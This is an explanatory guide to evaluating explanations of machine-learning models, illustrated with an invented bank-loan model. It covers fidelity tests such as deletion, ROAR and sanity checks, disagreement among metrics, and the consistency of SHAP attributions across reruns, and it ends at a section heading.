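# How to Evaluate Explanations of Machine-Learning Models

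## What is a model explanation, and how can it be tested?

A machine-learning model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using patterns learned from data, rather than rules written by a programmer. A bank's model might score how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and a hospital's might mark a fracture on an X-ray. Many of the most accurate models combine so many numbers in so many steps that nobody can follow how they produce a given output, which is why people call them black boxes. An explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. The research field that builds explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

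Explanations differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for one decision, such as a rejected loan application, from global interpretability, which means knowing which patterns hold in general. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* and found that most methods are local.

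### One refusal, explained five ways

Take an invented bank whose model uses four features of each applicant: yearly income, total debt, savings and years employed. The model returns a score from 0 to 100, the average applicant scores 62, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant earns $38,000, owes $21,000, has $2,000 saved and has been in work for one year. Her score is 44, so the bank refuses. It could explain the refusal to her in any of these ways:

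| Form | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Debt −14, savings −5, years employed −3, income +4 |
| Rule | If debt is more than half of income and savings are under $5,000, the model refuses. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With debt of $12,000 and everything else the same, the model would have approved the loan. |
| Similar past case | An earlier applicant with an income of $36,000, debt of $22,000, savings of $1,500 and two years in work did not repay. |
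| Written reason | "We refused the loan because you owe a lot for your income and have little saved." |

All five can be true at once, but she learns different things from them. The attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution, and here the numbers add up to −18, the gap between her score and the average. It includes years employed, which the rule leaves out, but unlike the counterfactual, it doesn't give her a target to aim for. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) defines a counterfactual as the minimal changes to feature values that would produce a different, usually more favourable, prediction.

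Nauta and colleagues sort these forms of explanation into fourteen categories based on the format of the output, with no separate category for counterfactuals. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) uses five categories and puts counterfactuals under examples.

Three kinds of method are common in the literature. The first is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced as a way to assign each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. It estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution to the output over all subsets of the other features. The loan case shows why subsets are needed. Suppose high debt alone would be enough for a refusal, and so would low savings. Hiding just one of these figures would not change the refusal,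 so a method that hides one feature at a time would assign no importance to either. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes the computational burden of using subsets. Their number doubles with every added feature (four features give sixteen), so in practice programs estimate the values from samples.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, either in one region of its inputs or everywhere, and presented as an explanation of it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local version, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. The rule in the table could have come from a surrogate, such as a small decision tree that the bank trained to copy its model's decisions.

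Saliency maps are feature attributions for images. They highlight the regions that most influenced the model's output, usually as a heatmap laid over the original image. A saliency map might help a radiologist by marking a fracture, but it isn't useful for a model whose inputs are four numeric features.

### Why there is no answer key

The bank can test the loan model's predictions by waiting to see who repays, but testing an explanation this way would require a record of the correct explanation, which its data don't include. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar writes that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that simulation comes closest to providing it. A researcher can invent a set of applicants for whom only debt decides repayment, train a model on them, and check that the explanation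 picks out debt. Nauta and colleagues point out that the researcher also has to confirm that the model learned this pattern, for instance by showing that its accuracy is almost perfect.

Asking whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people expect. It does not measure fidelity, which is how well the explanation matches what the model does (many writers say faithfulness or correctness instead). An explanation can be high on either measure and low on the other.

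Suppose the attribution for our applicant had shown her income counting heavily against her. A loan officer would call that absurd and might reject the explanation method, even though the method could be accurately reporting what the bank's model learned from skewed records in which higher earners defaulted more often. Robnik-Šikonja makes the general point that whether an explanation is correct does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. Dembinsky and colleagues work through the combinations of sound and flawed models and explanation methods. If an explanation looks odd, either the model or the method has failed, and inspecting the explanation more closely will not show which. If it looks sensible, both may be sound, or both may be flawed in ways that happen to produce a plausible explanation. Someone who judges an explanation by how it looks reaches the right conclusion only when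 both are sound.

Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. Nauta and colleagues review work showing that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in any picture without using a model. Such a map can look like a good explanation because it outlines the right object. Stefanowski describes the opposite case, in which image models consistently classified people wearing neckties as not smiling. A saliency map that highlighted the necktie would look wrong, but the fault was in the model, and anyone could have found the pattern by counting the wrong predictions without a map.

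People also confuse the two qualities in technical tests. Dembinsky and colleagues found in their review that the approach with the most papers (119) compares explanations with a known answer. That answer sometimes comes from simulated data, but often it is a region or a set of words that a person marked as relevant. They warn that the score then tends to reflect plausibility. In that case, a truthful explanation of a model that relies on irrelevant parts of the input will score low.

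### Three levels of test

If there is no known correct explanation to compare against, evaluators have to test an explanation in some other way. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted these tests into three levels by who takes part and what they do, and most later work on evaluation has kept their scheme.

An application-level test puts the explanation in front of its intended users while they do their real task. In Molnar's example, radiologists would test software that finds and marks fractures in X-rays. The experimenter can then measure whether the explanation serves its purpose, such as helping the radiologists catch more of the software's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the result compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human helps with the same task. Such tests need careful design and take up the time of highly paid people. They give direct evidence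 of whether the explanation achieves its goal, but only for that task and those users, so a result about radiologists would have to be tested again for loan officers.

In human-level tests, people do a simplified version of the task, and they are usually laypeople rather than experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change. Laypeople are easier and cheaper to recruit, and the experimenter can isolate a general question, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time.

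Cheaper evaluations can still take time. Stefanowski reports a survey comparing three methods that explain how a neural network recognises animals. After a pilot, the team limited the survey to ten familiar, easily recognised animals. The three methods drew their maps so differently that respondents got confused, so a student redrew all of them in one style. The survey received 148 completed responses. Respondents picked the explanations they thought best without knowing which method had made them. ProtoPNet scored highest with 1,045 points, and the other two methods scored 763 and 643.

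Respondents had also listed the body parts they considered important for recognising each animal. For some animals, these expectations correlated strongly with their choices, such as stripes for tigers and zebras and the trunk for elephants. This finding is about plausibility, because the task gave respondents no way to find out whether the network used the stripes. Forward simulation depends more on the model's behaviour, since a participant's prediction of the model's output is right or wrong whatever they think of the explanation.

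The lowest level of evaluation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally grounded evaluation, or a technical test for short, needs no human participants. A program computes a proxy for quality, and it can do so for thousands of explanations without ethics approval. Molnar's example is the depth of a decision tree, with shorter trees scoring better as long as they still predict well. Depth is worth measuring only if someone has already shown that people understand shallow trees better. Robnik-Šikonja cites some evidence for this, a user study in which the depth a reader had to go to for an answer affected comprehension more than anything else. Most proxies have less evidence behind them, and experiments are needed to find out whether technical scores predict what people gain from explanations.

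Researchers disagree about whether technical tests or experiments with people should come first. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider technical tests most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of model, though they also allow them when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, instead recommends establishing that an explanation is technically sound before showing it to anyone. The right order depends largely on what the technical test measures. If it uses tree depth as a proxy for human understanding, evidence from people has to come first. Fidelity is how well an explanation reflects the model, and user studies are a poor way to measure it. Some researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues argue that user studies even favour simple explanations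 that fit people's expectations over ones that reflect the model more closely.

Doshi-Velez and Kim advise choosing a level of evaluation that matches the claim. If the bank claims only that its rules are short, it can count the conditions, but if it claims that refused applicants learn how to qualify next time, it has to test that with refused applicants.

### Three lists of criteria

The levels determine who takes part in a test, but not which properties to test for. Researchers have proposed many lists of these properties. Stumpf and colleagues include a preliminary count by the philosopher Timo Speith, who found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications. Three lists give a fair idea of the range.

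The oldest of the lists of properties compared here comes from Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), in *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*. As Molnar presents it, the list has four properties of explanation methods (expressive power, translucency, portability and algorithmic complexity) and nine of individual explanations (accuracy, fidelity, consistency, stability, comprehensibility, certainty, degree of importance, novelty and representativeness). Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties, all with names beginning with "co". Dembinsky and colleagues compared earlier lists and reduced them to seven properties. The table shows the main overlaps.

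| Question | Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match the model? | Fidelity | Correctness, completeness | Fidelity |
| Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Stability | Continuity | Continuity |
| Is it easy to take in? | Comprehensibility | Compactness, covariate complexity | Parsimony |
| Does it fit what people expect? | – | Coherence | Plausibility |
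| Does it suit the user? | – | Context, controllability | – |
| What form does it take? | Expressive power | Composition | – |
| How many cases does it cover? | Representativeness | – | Coverage |
| How cheaply and widely can one apply it? | Algorithmic complexity, portability, translucency | – | Efficiency |
| What does "consistency" compare? | Different models with similar predictions | Identical inputs; also models with identical outputs | Repeated runs on the same input and model |

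The gaps are partly deliberate. Dembinsky and colleagues left out the user's needs and the form of the explanation because they wanted only properties that a program can measure. The Dagstuhl participants found the same limitation in the taxonomy they started from. Stumpf and colleagues list what the participants found missing, including trust, reliance, mental effort and how well a person and a system perform together. Anyone who works only from a technical list may overlook whether the explanation helped anyone.

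The last row, consistency, is the most problematic. Suppose the bank runs its explanation program twice on our applicant and gets the same attribution both times. The method is consistent by Dembinsky and colleagues' definition. Now the bank trains a second model on the same records, with nearly the same decisions, and the attribution for her shifts from debt to savings. Consistency is low by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec's definition. This may not be a defect. Molnar points out that two models can reach similar predictions using different features, in which case their explanations ought to differ. Dembinsky and colleagues dropped the comparison between models for this reason. Nauta and colleagues keep part of it, saying that a method that observes only inputs and outputs should give the same explanation for two models that agree on every input. Stefanowski uses the name "identity" for the requirement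 that identical examples get identical explanations.

A claim that explanations are "consistent" means little until the writer states whether the run, input, method, model or date changed. Other terms are ambiguous too. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys and found the same metric names with different definitions, and different names for the same property. They propose that the inventors of each new metric publish a short card stating the property it targets, the level of test, its assumptions and known failures, and how a method could score well without getting any better. They acknowledge that the card would not settle which definitions are right, but readers could see which one was in use.

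### What researchers test in practice

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing, while 58% used some quantitative measure and 22% tested with users. Domain experts took part in 23% of those user studies, or about 5% of all the papers. Reliance on anecdotes fell over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%. The papers that measured properties of explanations mostly measured one or two, and those that measured only one often chose coherence, meaning plausibility.

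A newer count found a much lower share. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 128 papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%, that tested their explanations on people. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and read only the 253 matches, so they missed any user study not described there in those terms. They argue that even a tenfold undercount would put the share at only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' 22% is about thirty times the 0.7% figure, although it comes from selected conferences and a different way of counting. The true share across the whole field is probably in between. Perhaps more telling, thirteen of the studies that Suh and colleagues read gave no number of participants, and many asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether people found the method explainable.

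Many technical tests of explanations exist. Dembinsky and colleagues gathered more than 400 metrics from 362 papers and merged those that work alike into 41 groups. Just over half of the groups measure fidelity, 18 of them fully and three in part. Twelve address plausibility. Only two address consistency, partly because its definition is narrow. Continuity is counted separately, with six groups, and checking whether repeated runs agree is fairly simple. Despite the number of fidelity metrics, they found no generally accepted way to measure fidelity. Few metrics for any property come with a threshold for a good score, so for now they advise comparing a score with that of a naive or random explanation.

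## Does the explanation match what the model does?

Researchers have five main ways to measure fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Each has a weakness that can give a poor explanation a good score, or a good explanation a poor one, so it helps to know how a method works before trusting its result. An explanation with low fidelity misdescribes the model, and even an accurate one may not help anyone.

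To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the bank now uses a much simpler model:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × debt + 0.2 × savings

Each feature is 1 if it is favourable and 0 if it isn't, so an applicant with a high income, low debt and large savings scores 1. Going by the weights, income matters most, then debt, then savings.

### Rebuilding the model's predictions

The simplest check of a surrogate model is to run it and the original on new applicants and count how often they agree:

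agreement = applicants who get the same decision from both ÷ all applicants

If a surrogate matches the model on 930 of 1,000 applicants, agreement is 93%. When the outputs are scores rather than decisions, researchers can use R² instead:

R² = 1 − Σ(model's score − surrogate's score)² ÷ Σ(model's score − average score)²

A perfect copy gets 1, and a surrogate that gives everyone the average score gets 0.

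Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, build a predictor from feature attributions, which make no predictions by themselves. For each feature, they plot the attributions from many cases against the feature's value and draw a curve through the averages. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read each feature's attribution off its curve and add up the results. They avoid putting a more flexible model on top of the attributions because it could learn things that the explanation doesn't contain.

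One study compared several explanation methods on 13 real datasets, where features tend to depend on one another, and SHAP scored best. When features were independent, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction at each value of a feature. A ranking of methods from one dataset may therefore not hold for another.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. For example, if applicants with low debt nearly always have large savings, a rule that uses only savings can reproduce the decisions of a model that uses only debt.

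Selbæk and Hammer also warn against a construction that can score well without using the individual attributions. SHAP values always add up to the gap between the model's output and the average, which was −18 for the refused applicant in the earlier example. If a new applicant's score is predicted by averaging these totals over similar applicants, the prediction is the same however the method divides each total among the features. An attribution that assigned all 18 points to years employed would do just as well as the true one.

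### Deleting features one at a time

The deletion test checks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest really move the output. A program deletes the features in the order of their claimed importance, records the model's score after each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. With n features, where s₀ is the starting score and sₙ is the score after the last deletion:

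area = (½s₀ + s₁ + … + sₙ₋₁ + ½sₙ) ÷ n

For the applicant who scores 1, a feature is deleted by setting it to 0. Deleting income, then debt, then savings gives scores of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the area under the score curve is 0.4. Deleting them in reverse order gives 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, and an area of 0.6. The lower area indicates the better ranking, because the score falls sooner when the most important features are deleted first.

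In the insertion test, the program starts with every feature deleted and restores them in order of importance, so a higher area is better. Here the good ranking gets 0.6 and the reverse gets 0.4. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 0.2 for the good ranking and −0.2 for the reverse.

The result depends on what replaces a deleted feature. Suppose that 90% of the bank's applicants have a favourable income, 50% have favourable debt and 10% have favourable savings. Instead of setting a deleted feature to 0, the program could set it to its average across applicants (0.9 for income, 0.5 for debt or 0.1 for savings).

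| Replacement | Order of deletion | Scores | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Income, debt, savings | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 |
| Zero | Savings, debt, income | 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 |
| Average | Income, debt, savings | 1, 0.95, 0.80, 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Average | Savings, debt, income | 1, 0.82, 0.67, 0.62 | 0.77 |

Savings should now come first, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. Neither replacement is wrong. Replacing a feature with zero measures how much the applicant would lose if that feature were unfavourable, while replacing it with the average measures how much it sets her apart from other applicants. Her savings set her apart because large savings are rare.

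Picard, Boissin and colleagues proved in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) that this happens even for linear models like this one. One group of attribution methods gets the best possible deletion score if the tester replaces features with zero, and a different group does if the tester adds random noise instead. They found the same instability when they ran more than 15 methods on an image-recognition network and varied the replacement. A tester who wants a particular method to win could choose the replacement that favours it.

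Deletion can also create inputs unlike any the model was trained on. Networks aren't normally trained on photographs with a black hole where a dog's head should be, so if the model's confidence drops, the cause may be the missing head or the strange hole. Gipiškis and Kurasova note that a method could therefore score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the picture look as unnatural as possible. They also note that deletion can underrate a good explanation when features overlap, because the model can still use a feature that remains.

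Picard and colleagues found that insertion's rankings changed much less with the choice of replacement, but insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. It tends to give the highest score to whichever method restores a recognisable picture fastest. None of the standard replacements they tested solved the problem, and those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each model, a replacement image that leaves the model's last internal layer inactive. This improved the trade-off but did not remove it.

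### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with unfamiliar inputs by making them familiar. Their test, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top share of pixels, such as 10% or 90%, with the average colour.
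3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered images, five times over.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

The comparison in the last step amounts to a simple formula:

advantage over chance = accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removing the top-ranked pixels

A positive number means that the method found pixels that mattered more than randomly chosen ones.

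"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" draws its main evidence for retraining from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A network that was 76.68% accurate on the original images fell to 0.5% when a randomly chosen 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. So about 13 of the 76 lost percentage points reflected missing information, and the rest came from showing the network images unlike those it was trained on.

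Three widely used methods did no better than random rankings when the model was retrained, although they had seemed to work without retraining. One of them was the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random rankings.

The drawback of retraining is that the test no longer uses the model that the method explained. Suppose the bank's model relies on debt, and savings carry the same information. An accurate attribution ranks debt first. When debt is removed, the retrained model uses savings instead and stays accurate, so the accurate attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They recommend removing features at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in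 accuracy once the last redundant copy is gone. *GANMEX* (2020), which introduced a method for explaining why an image belongs to one class rather than another, treats ROAR scores as evidence about which features matter in the dataset. That interpretation seems right. ROAR can help a researcher choose between methods, but it can't show whether one applicant's explanation matches the model that refused her.

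The test is also expensive. Hooker and colleagues had to create 540 altered datasets and train five networks on each.

### Randomising the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone replaces them with random numbers, an explanation of the network should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test. They randomised a network layer by layer, starting from the output, and after each step compared the new saliency map with the original. One of their measures was Spearman's rank correlation:

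ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pixels and d is the difference between a pixel's rank in one map and its rank in the other. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. A low result is good. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, would get 1 and fail.

A second version of the test uses a copy of the network trained on shuffled labels, which it had to memorise. If the copy's map for an image is the same as the original network's, the map can't be showing anything about how images relate to their labels.

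Plain gradients passed these checks, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. Maps from both failing methods hardly changed however much of the network the researchers randomised. For some other methods, the result depended on the measure. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Their correlation with the original maps stayed high if the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, but fell to zero almost immediately when they took this into account.

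Passing the test is weak evidence of fidelity because it shows only that the map depends on the parameters, and that dependence could be meaningless. Plain gradients passed this test but did no better than chance in ROAR.

Even a failed test is open to dispute, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the data. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, guided backpropagation passed. It highlighted the right object and produced a visibly different map for a random network. The original failures may partly reflect the use of pictures with a single prominent object, where the maps for a random network and a trained one can have the same outline.

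### Using a model whose reasons are known

If researchers know how a model works, they can compare an explanation with the truth. A common measure is the mean squared error over the features:

error = Σ(attribution − true contribution)² ÷ number of features

For the applicant who scores 1, the true contributions measured against zero are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An explanation that gave 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would have a mean squared error of about 0.007. Measured against the average applicant, the true contributions are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18, so a tester has to use the same reference point as the explanation method.

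Many benchmarks train a model on artificial data instead of using a transparent one. The data might describe invented loan applicants whose repayment depends only on debt. These benchmarks assume that the model learned the intended rule, but even near-perfect accuracy doesn't prove that it did. If savings always move with debt in the data, the model may learn to use savings instead, and an explanation that truthfully reports this would get a bad score. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that true labels for a model's explanations require perfect knowledge of the model.

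Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid the assumption by setting the parameters of small neural networks by hand. Each network has one kind of behaviour that an attribution method might handle wrongly, much as programmers write small tests for single parts of their code. In one, a feature can cancel another. Their example is a patient's normal temperature, which usually suggests a lower risk of death but means little if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. In another, a feature's value of zero is informative, as with a heart rate of zero, but a method that multiplies by the value would wrongly give the feature no importance. The benchmark also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented one of the methods.

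This is the most trustworthy of the five tests for the models it covers. But those models are small and artificial, so success on them doesn't show that a method will work on the bank's model. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't explain a cancelled feature in a tiny network is unlikely to do better in a large one.

### How often the metrics disagree

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) present LATEC, the largest benchmark of metrics covered here. They scored 17 saliency methods with 20 metrics, 11 of them for fidelity, on images and two kinds of 3D data. They examined 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset.

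The fidelity metrics often contradicted each other. One method for explaining transformers, a type of neural network, ranked first out of 17 methods on three fidelity metrics for images and 16th or 17th on three others. A researcher who used only one or two metrics could have concluded that it was the best method or one of the worst, depending on which they chose.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method were closer together than random ranks would be. For four of the methods, this was true in only about 27% of cases. That figure is for images and averages over metrics of fidelity, stability and complexity, not just fidelity. The metrics agreed in a large majority of cases for three other methods, including Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. But they mostly agreed that Kernel SHAP did poorly, and it ranked 13th or lower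 on nine of the 11 fidelity metrics for images. Disagreement depended little on the choice of network or dataset.

LATEC covers only images and 3D data. For tables like the bank's, *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 papers and warns that fidelity results often change when the tester adjusts the settings.

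Better settings would not remove all of the disagreement, because some metrics measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared three of them:

- **Sufficiency** = original score − score with only the named features. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** = original score − score without the named features. Higher is better.
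- **Infidelity** = average of (change that the attributions predict − actual change)². Lower is better.

They proved that any two of these metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, suppose a model's refusal score is 0.8 if an applicant has high debt or low savings (or both), plus 0.2 if she has only just started work. An applicant with all three problems gets 1. One explanation is her debt and another is her short employment. Debt alone would give 0.8, which is 0.2 below her full score, so its sufficiency is 0.2. That is better than the 0.8 for employment, because lower is better on this metric. But removing her debt doesn't change her score, because her low savings still add 0.8. The comprehensiveness of debt is therefore 0, which is worse than the 0.2 for employment.

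Unlike deletion area, infidelity depends on the size of the attributions. In the bank's simple model, attributions of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 put the features in the right order, so they get the best deletion area. Infidelity would penalise them, because they imply that losing a favourable income lowers the output by 0.9 points, when it actually lowers it by 0.5.

### Testing the metrics themselves

One response to these disagreements is to test the metrics. Hedström and colleagues built a tool called MetaQuantus for this purpose. They argue that nobody can check directly whether a metric measures fidelity, since that would require the true explanations, but it is possible to check whether the metric behaves sensibly. They add noise to the image or to the model's parameters. If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, the metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods should stay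 about the same. If the noise is strong enough to change the prediction, the scores should change and get worse. This gives four results between 0 and 1, which they average:

meta-consistency = (steady scores + steady rankings + changed scores + worse scores) ÷ 4

On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a form of the deletion test, scored 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which checks whether attributions rise and fall with the changes in output, scored 0.480. The weakest part of faithfulness correlation was its rankings. After weak noise, an explanation method kept its rank only about a third of the time, which is about what random rankings would achieve with the three methods Hedström and colleagues compared.

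A high result shows that a metric is reliable, but not that it is valid. Hedström and colleagues themselves caution that a metric could respond to noise as expected and still measure the wrong thing.

Selbæk and Hammer came closer to testing validity by deliberately damaging explanations, so that they knew which version was worse. They shuffled the values in an explanation or added noise, then checked whether six metrics gave the damaged version a worse score. Infidelity failed to detect shuffling, and two metrics that reward simple explanations scored the damaged versions better than the originals. Infidelity's failure is more serious because it is meant to measure fidelity, while the other two are not. Selbæk and Hammer also cite earlier work in which several popular fidelity metrics gave wrong scores even on transparent models.

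Another response is to report more than one metric. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting a diverse set and any disagreements among them. Klein and colleagues suggest giving each method's average rank and the spread of its ranks, so readers can see when an average hides disagreement. More metrics won't help much if they share a flaw, though. Unnatural inputs can mislead both deletion and pixel-flipping, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between deletion and a known-answer test.

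Readers also need to know the settings. Gipiškis and Kurasova, for example, filled out one of their evaluation cards for deletion. It lists the assumption that the replacement value is meaningful, the sensitivity of the results to that value, and the risk from unnatural inputs. When deletion and insertion conflict, they recommend giving deletion priority if testers need to find the features the model needs, as in a safety audit. Anyone who reports a deletion score could include the same information in a few lines.

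Shanklin and colleagues think the choice of metric should follow from what the explanation claims. They apply this to the notices US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to list the principal reasons. If a notice gives debt as a reason, it could mean that debt alone was enough for a refusal, which calls for a sufficiency test. It could also mean that the applicant would have done better without the debt, which calls for a comprehensiveness test. They examined a procedure a US bank proposed for choosing the reasons, based on average contributions, and found that the purpose and rules of the notice justify some of the procedure's choices but leave others open.

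## Do similar cases get similar explanations, now and after the model changes?

A consistency test compares explanations with each other instead of with the model. It doesn't need a correct explanation for reference, so a bank could run one on every applicant. Interpreting the result is harder, since two explanations can differ because the explanation method is unreliable or because the model treats the two cases differently. Which is more likely depends on what changed between the two cases.

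| What changes | What stays fixed | When disagreement is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Method, model, input | Whenever it is large enough to change what a reader concludes |
| The input, slightly | Method, model | When the model treats both inputs alike |
| The method | Model, input | When both methods claim to measure the same thing |
| The model, with accuracy about equal | Method, input, training data | When the models behave alike on every input |
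| The date, before and after an update | Method, input | When the update left the model's behaviour unchanged |

Stability means only the comparison between similar inputs.

### Measuring the difference

The refused applicant's attribution was debt −14, savings −5, income +4 and years employed −3. Suppose a second run of the same program gives debt −14, years employed −5, income +4 and savings −3. The simplest way to compare the two is vector distance:

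vector distance = √Σ(attribution in run 1 − attribution in run 2)²

Here it is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, which seems small beside the 14 points for debt. But if the bank gives her only the top three features, she will get a different list. Top-k Jaccard distance compares the sets of k features with the largest attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Jaccard distance = 1 − features on both lists ÷ features on either list

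The top-three lists are {income, debt, savings} and {income, debt, years employed}. They share two of the four features that appear in either list, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The only other possible distances between top-three lists are 0 when they are identical, 0.8 when they share one feature, and 1 when they share none.

Jaccard distance ignores the order within each list. Rank-biased overlap takes order into account and gives the top places more weight. For each depth, it uses the share of features that the two rankings have in common down to that point, so A₂ is the overlap between the two top-two lists. With n features:

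overlap = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + … + pⁿ⁻¹Aₙ) + pⁿAₙ

The number p, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight falls. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets p to 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four features, and reports 1 minus the overlap as a distance. In the example, A₁ to A₄ are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, and the distance is about 0.14.

If the second run had instead swapped debt and savings at the top of the original ranking, this distance would have been 0.25, while the top-three Jaccard distance would have been 0. The two measures would therefore give different results for which rerun changed the explanation more. Jaccard distance suits a bank that sends an unordered list of reasons, but rank-biased overlap is a better fit if the bank names a main reason.

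### Running the same method twice

SHAP measures the contributions of features by replacing their values with values from other cases, known as the background. To save time, programs often use a random sample of 100 cases as the background. Another sample contains different people, so the attributions change even though the model and the applicant haven't.

The top three features in an explanation can all change from one run to the next. Hwang and colleagues describe a loan applicant whom a neural network rated a bad risk with 94% probability. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

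To find out where such differences come from, they used two seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. One seed controlled how the model was trained, and the other which background cases SHAP drew. They changed one seed at a time over five runs, which gave ten pairs of explanations for each person. Retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than redrawing the background on two small datasets, but less on two large ones. This doesn't fully separate the two effects, because SHAP also samples subsets of features, and the second seed didn't always control that sampling.

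They also needed a way to decide whether a distance was large. For rankings, they shuffled a common order slightly at random to get two versions and measured the average distance between them. They repeated this with different amounts of shuffling and used the lowest average as the baseline. For vector distance, they divided a fixed total at random among the features.

The clearest results come from FT-Transformer, a type of neural network, on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers. Across 9,000 borrowers, 49% of the comparisons between reruns exceeded the top-three baseline, while the share exceeding the vector-distance baseline rounded to 0%. The leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. For about two thirds of borrowers, the five runs did not all have the same leading feature.

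The 49% counts every change in the top-three list, because the baseline was below 0.5, the smallest possible distance between two different lists. It fell to 19% when the background grew from 100 cases to 1,600. This dataset was also the worst of the four for this network; on the other three, the figure was between 24% and 30%. On the two small datasets, the leading feature changed in only about 4% to 6% of comparisons.

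Vector distance missed the changes because many attributions were small and close together, so a tiny shift could reorder them. For several models on Give Me Some Credit, explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

This kind of disagreement is a fault in the explanation program, since neither the applicant nor the model has changed. If two runs give different top-three lists, at least one list is wrong. More computation fixes the problem. On a small medical dataset, the disagreement rounded to zero when the background included all 313 training cases. But explaining all 9,000 borrowers once with a background of 100 took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, and a full background for Give Me Some Credit would include 36,000 training cases.

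### Comparing similar inputs

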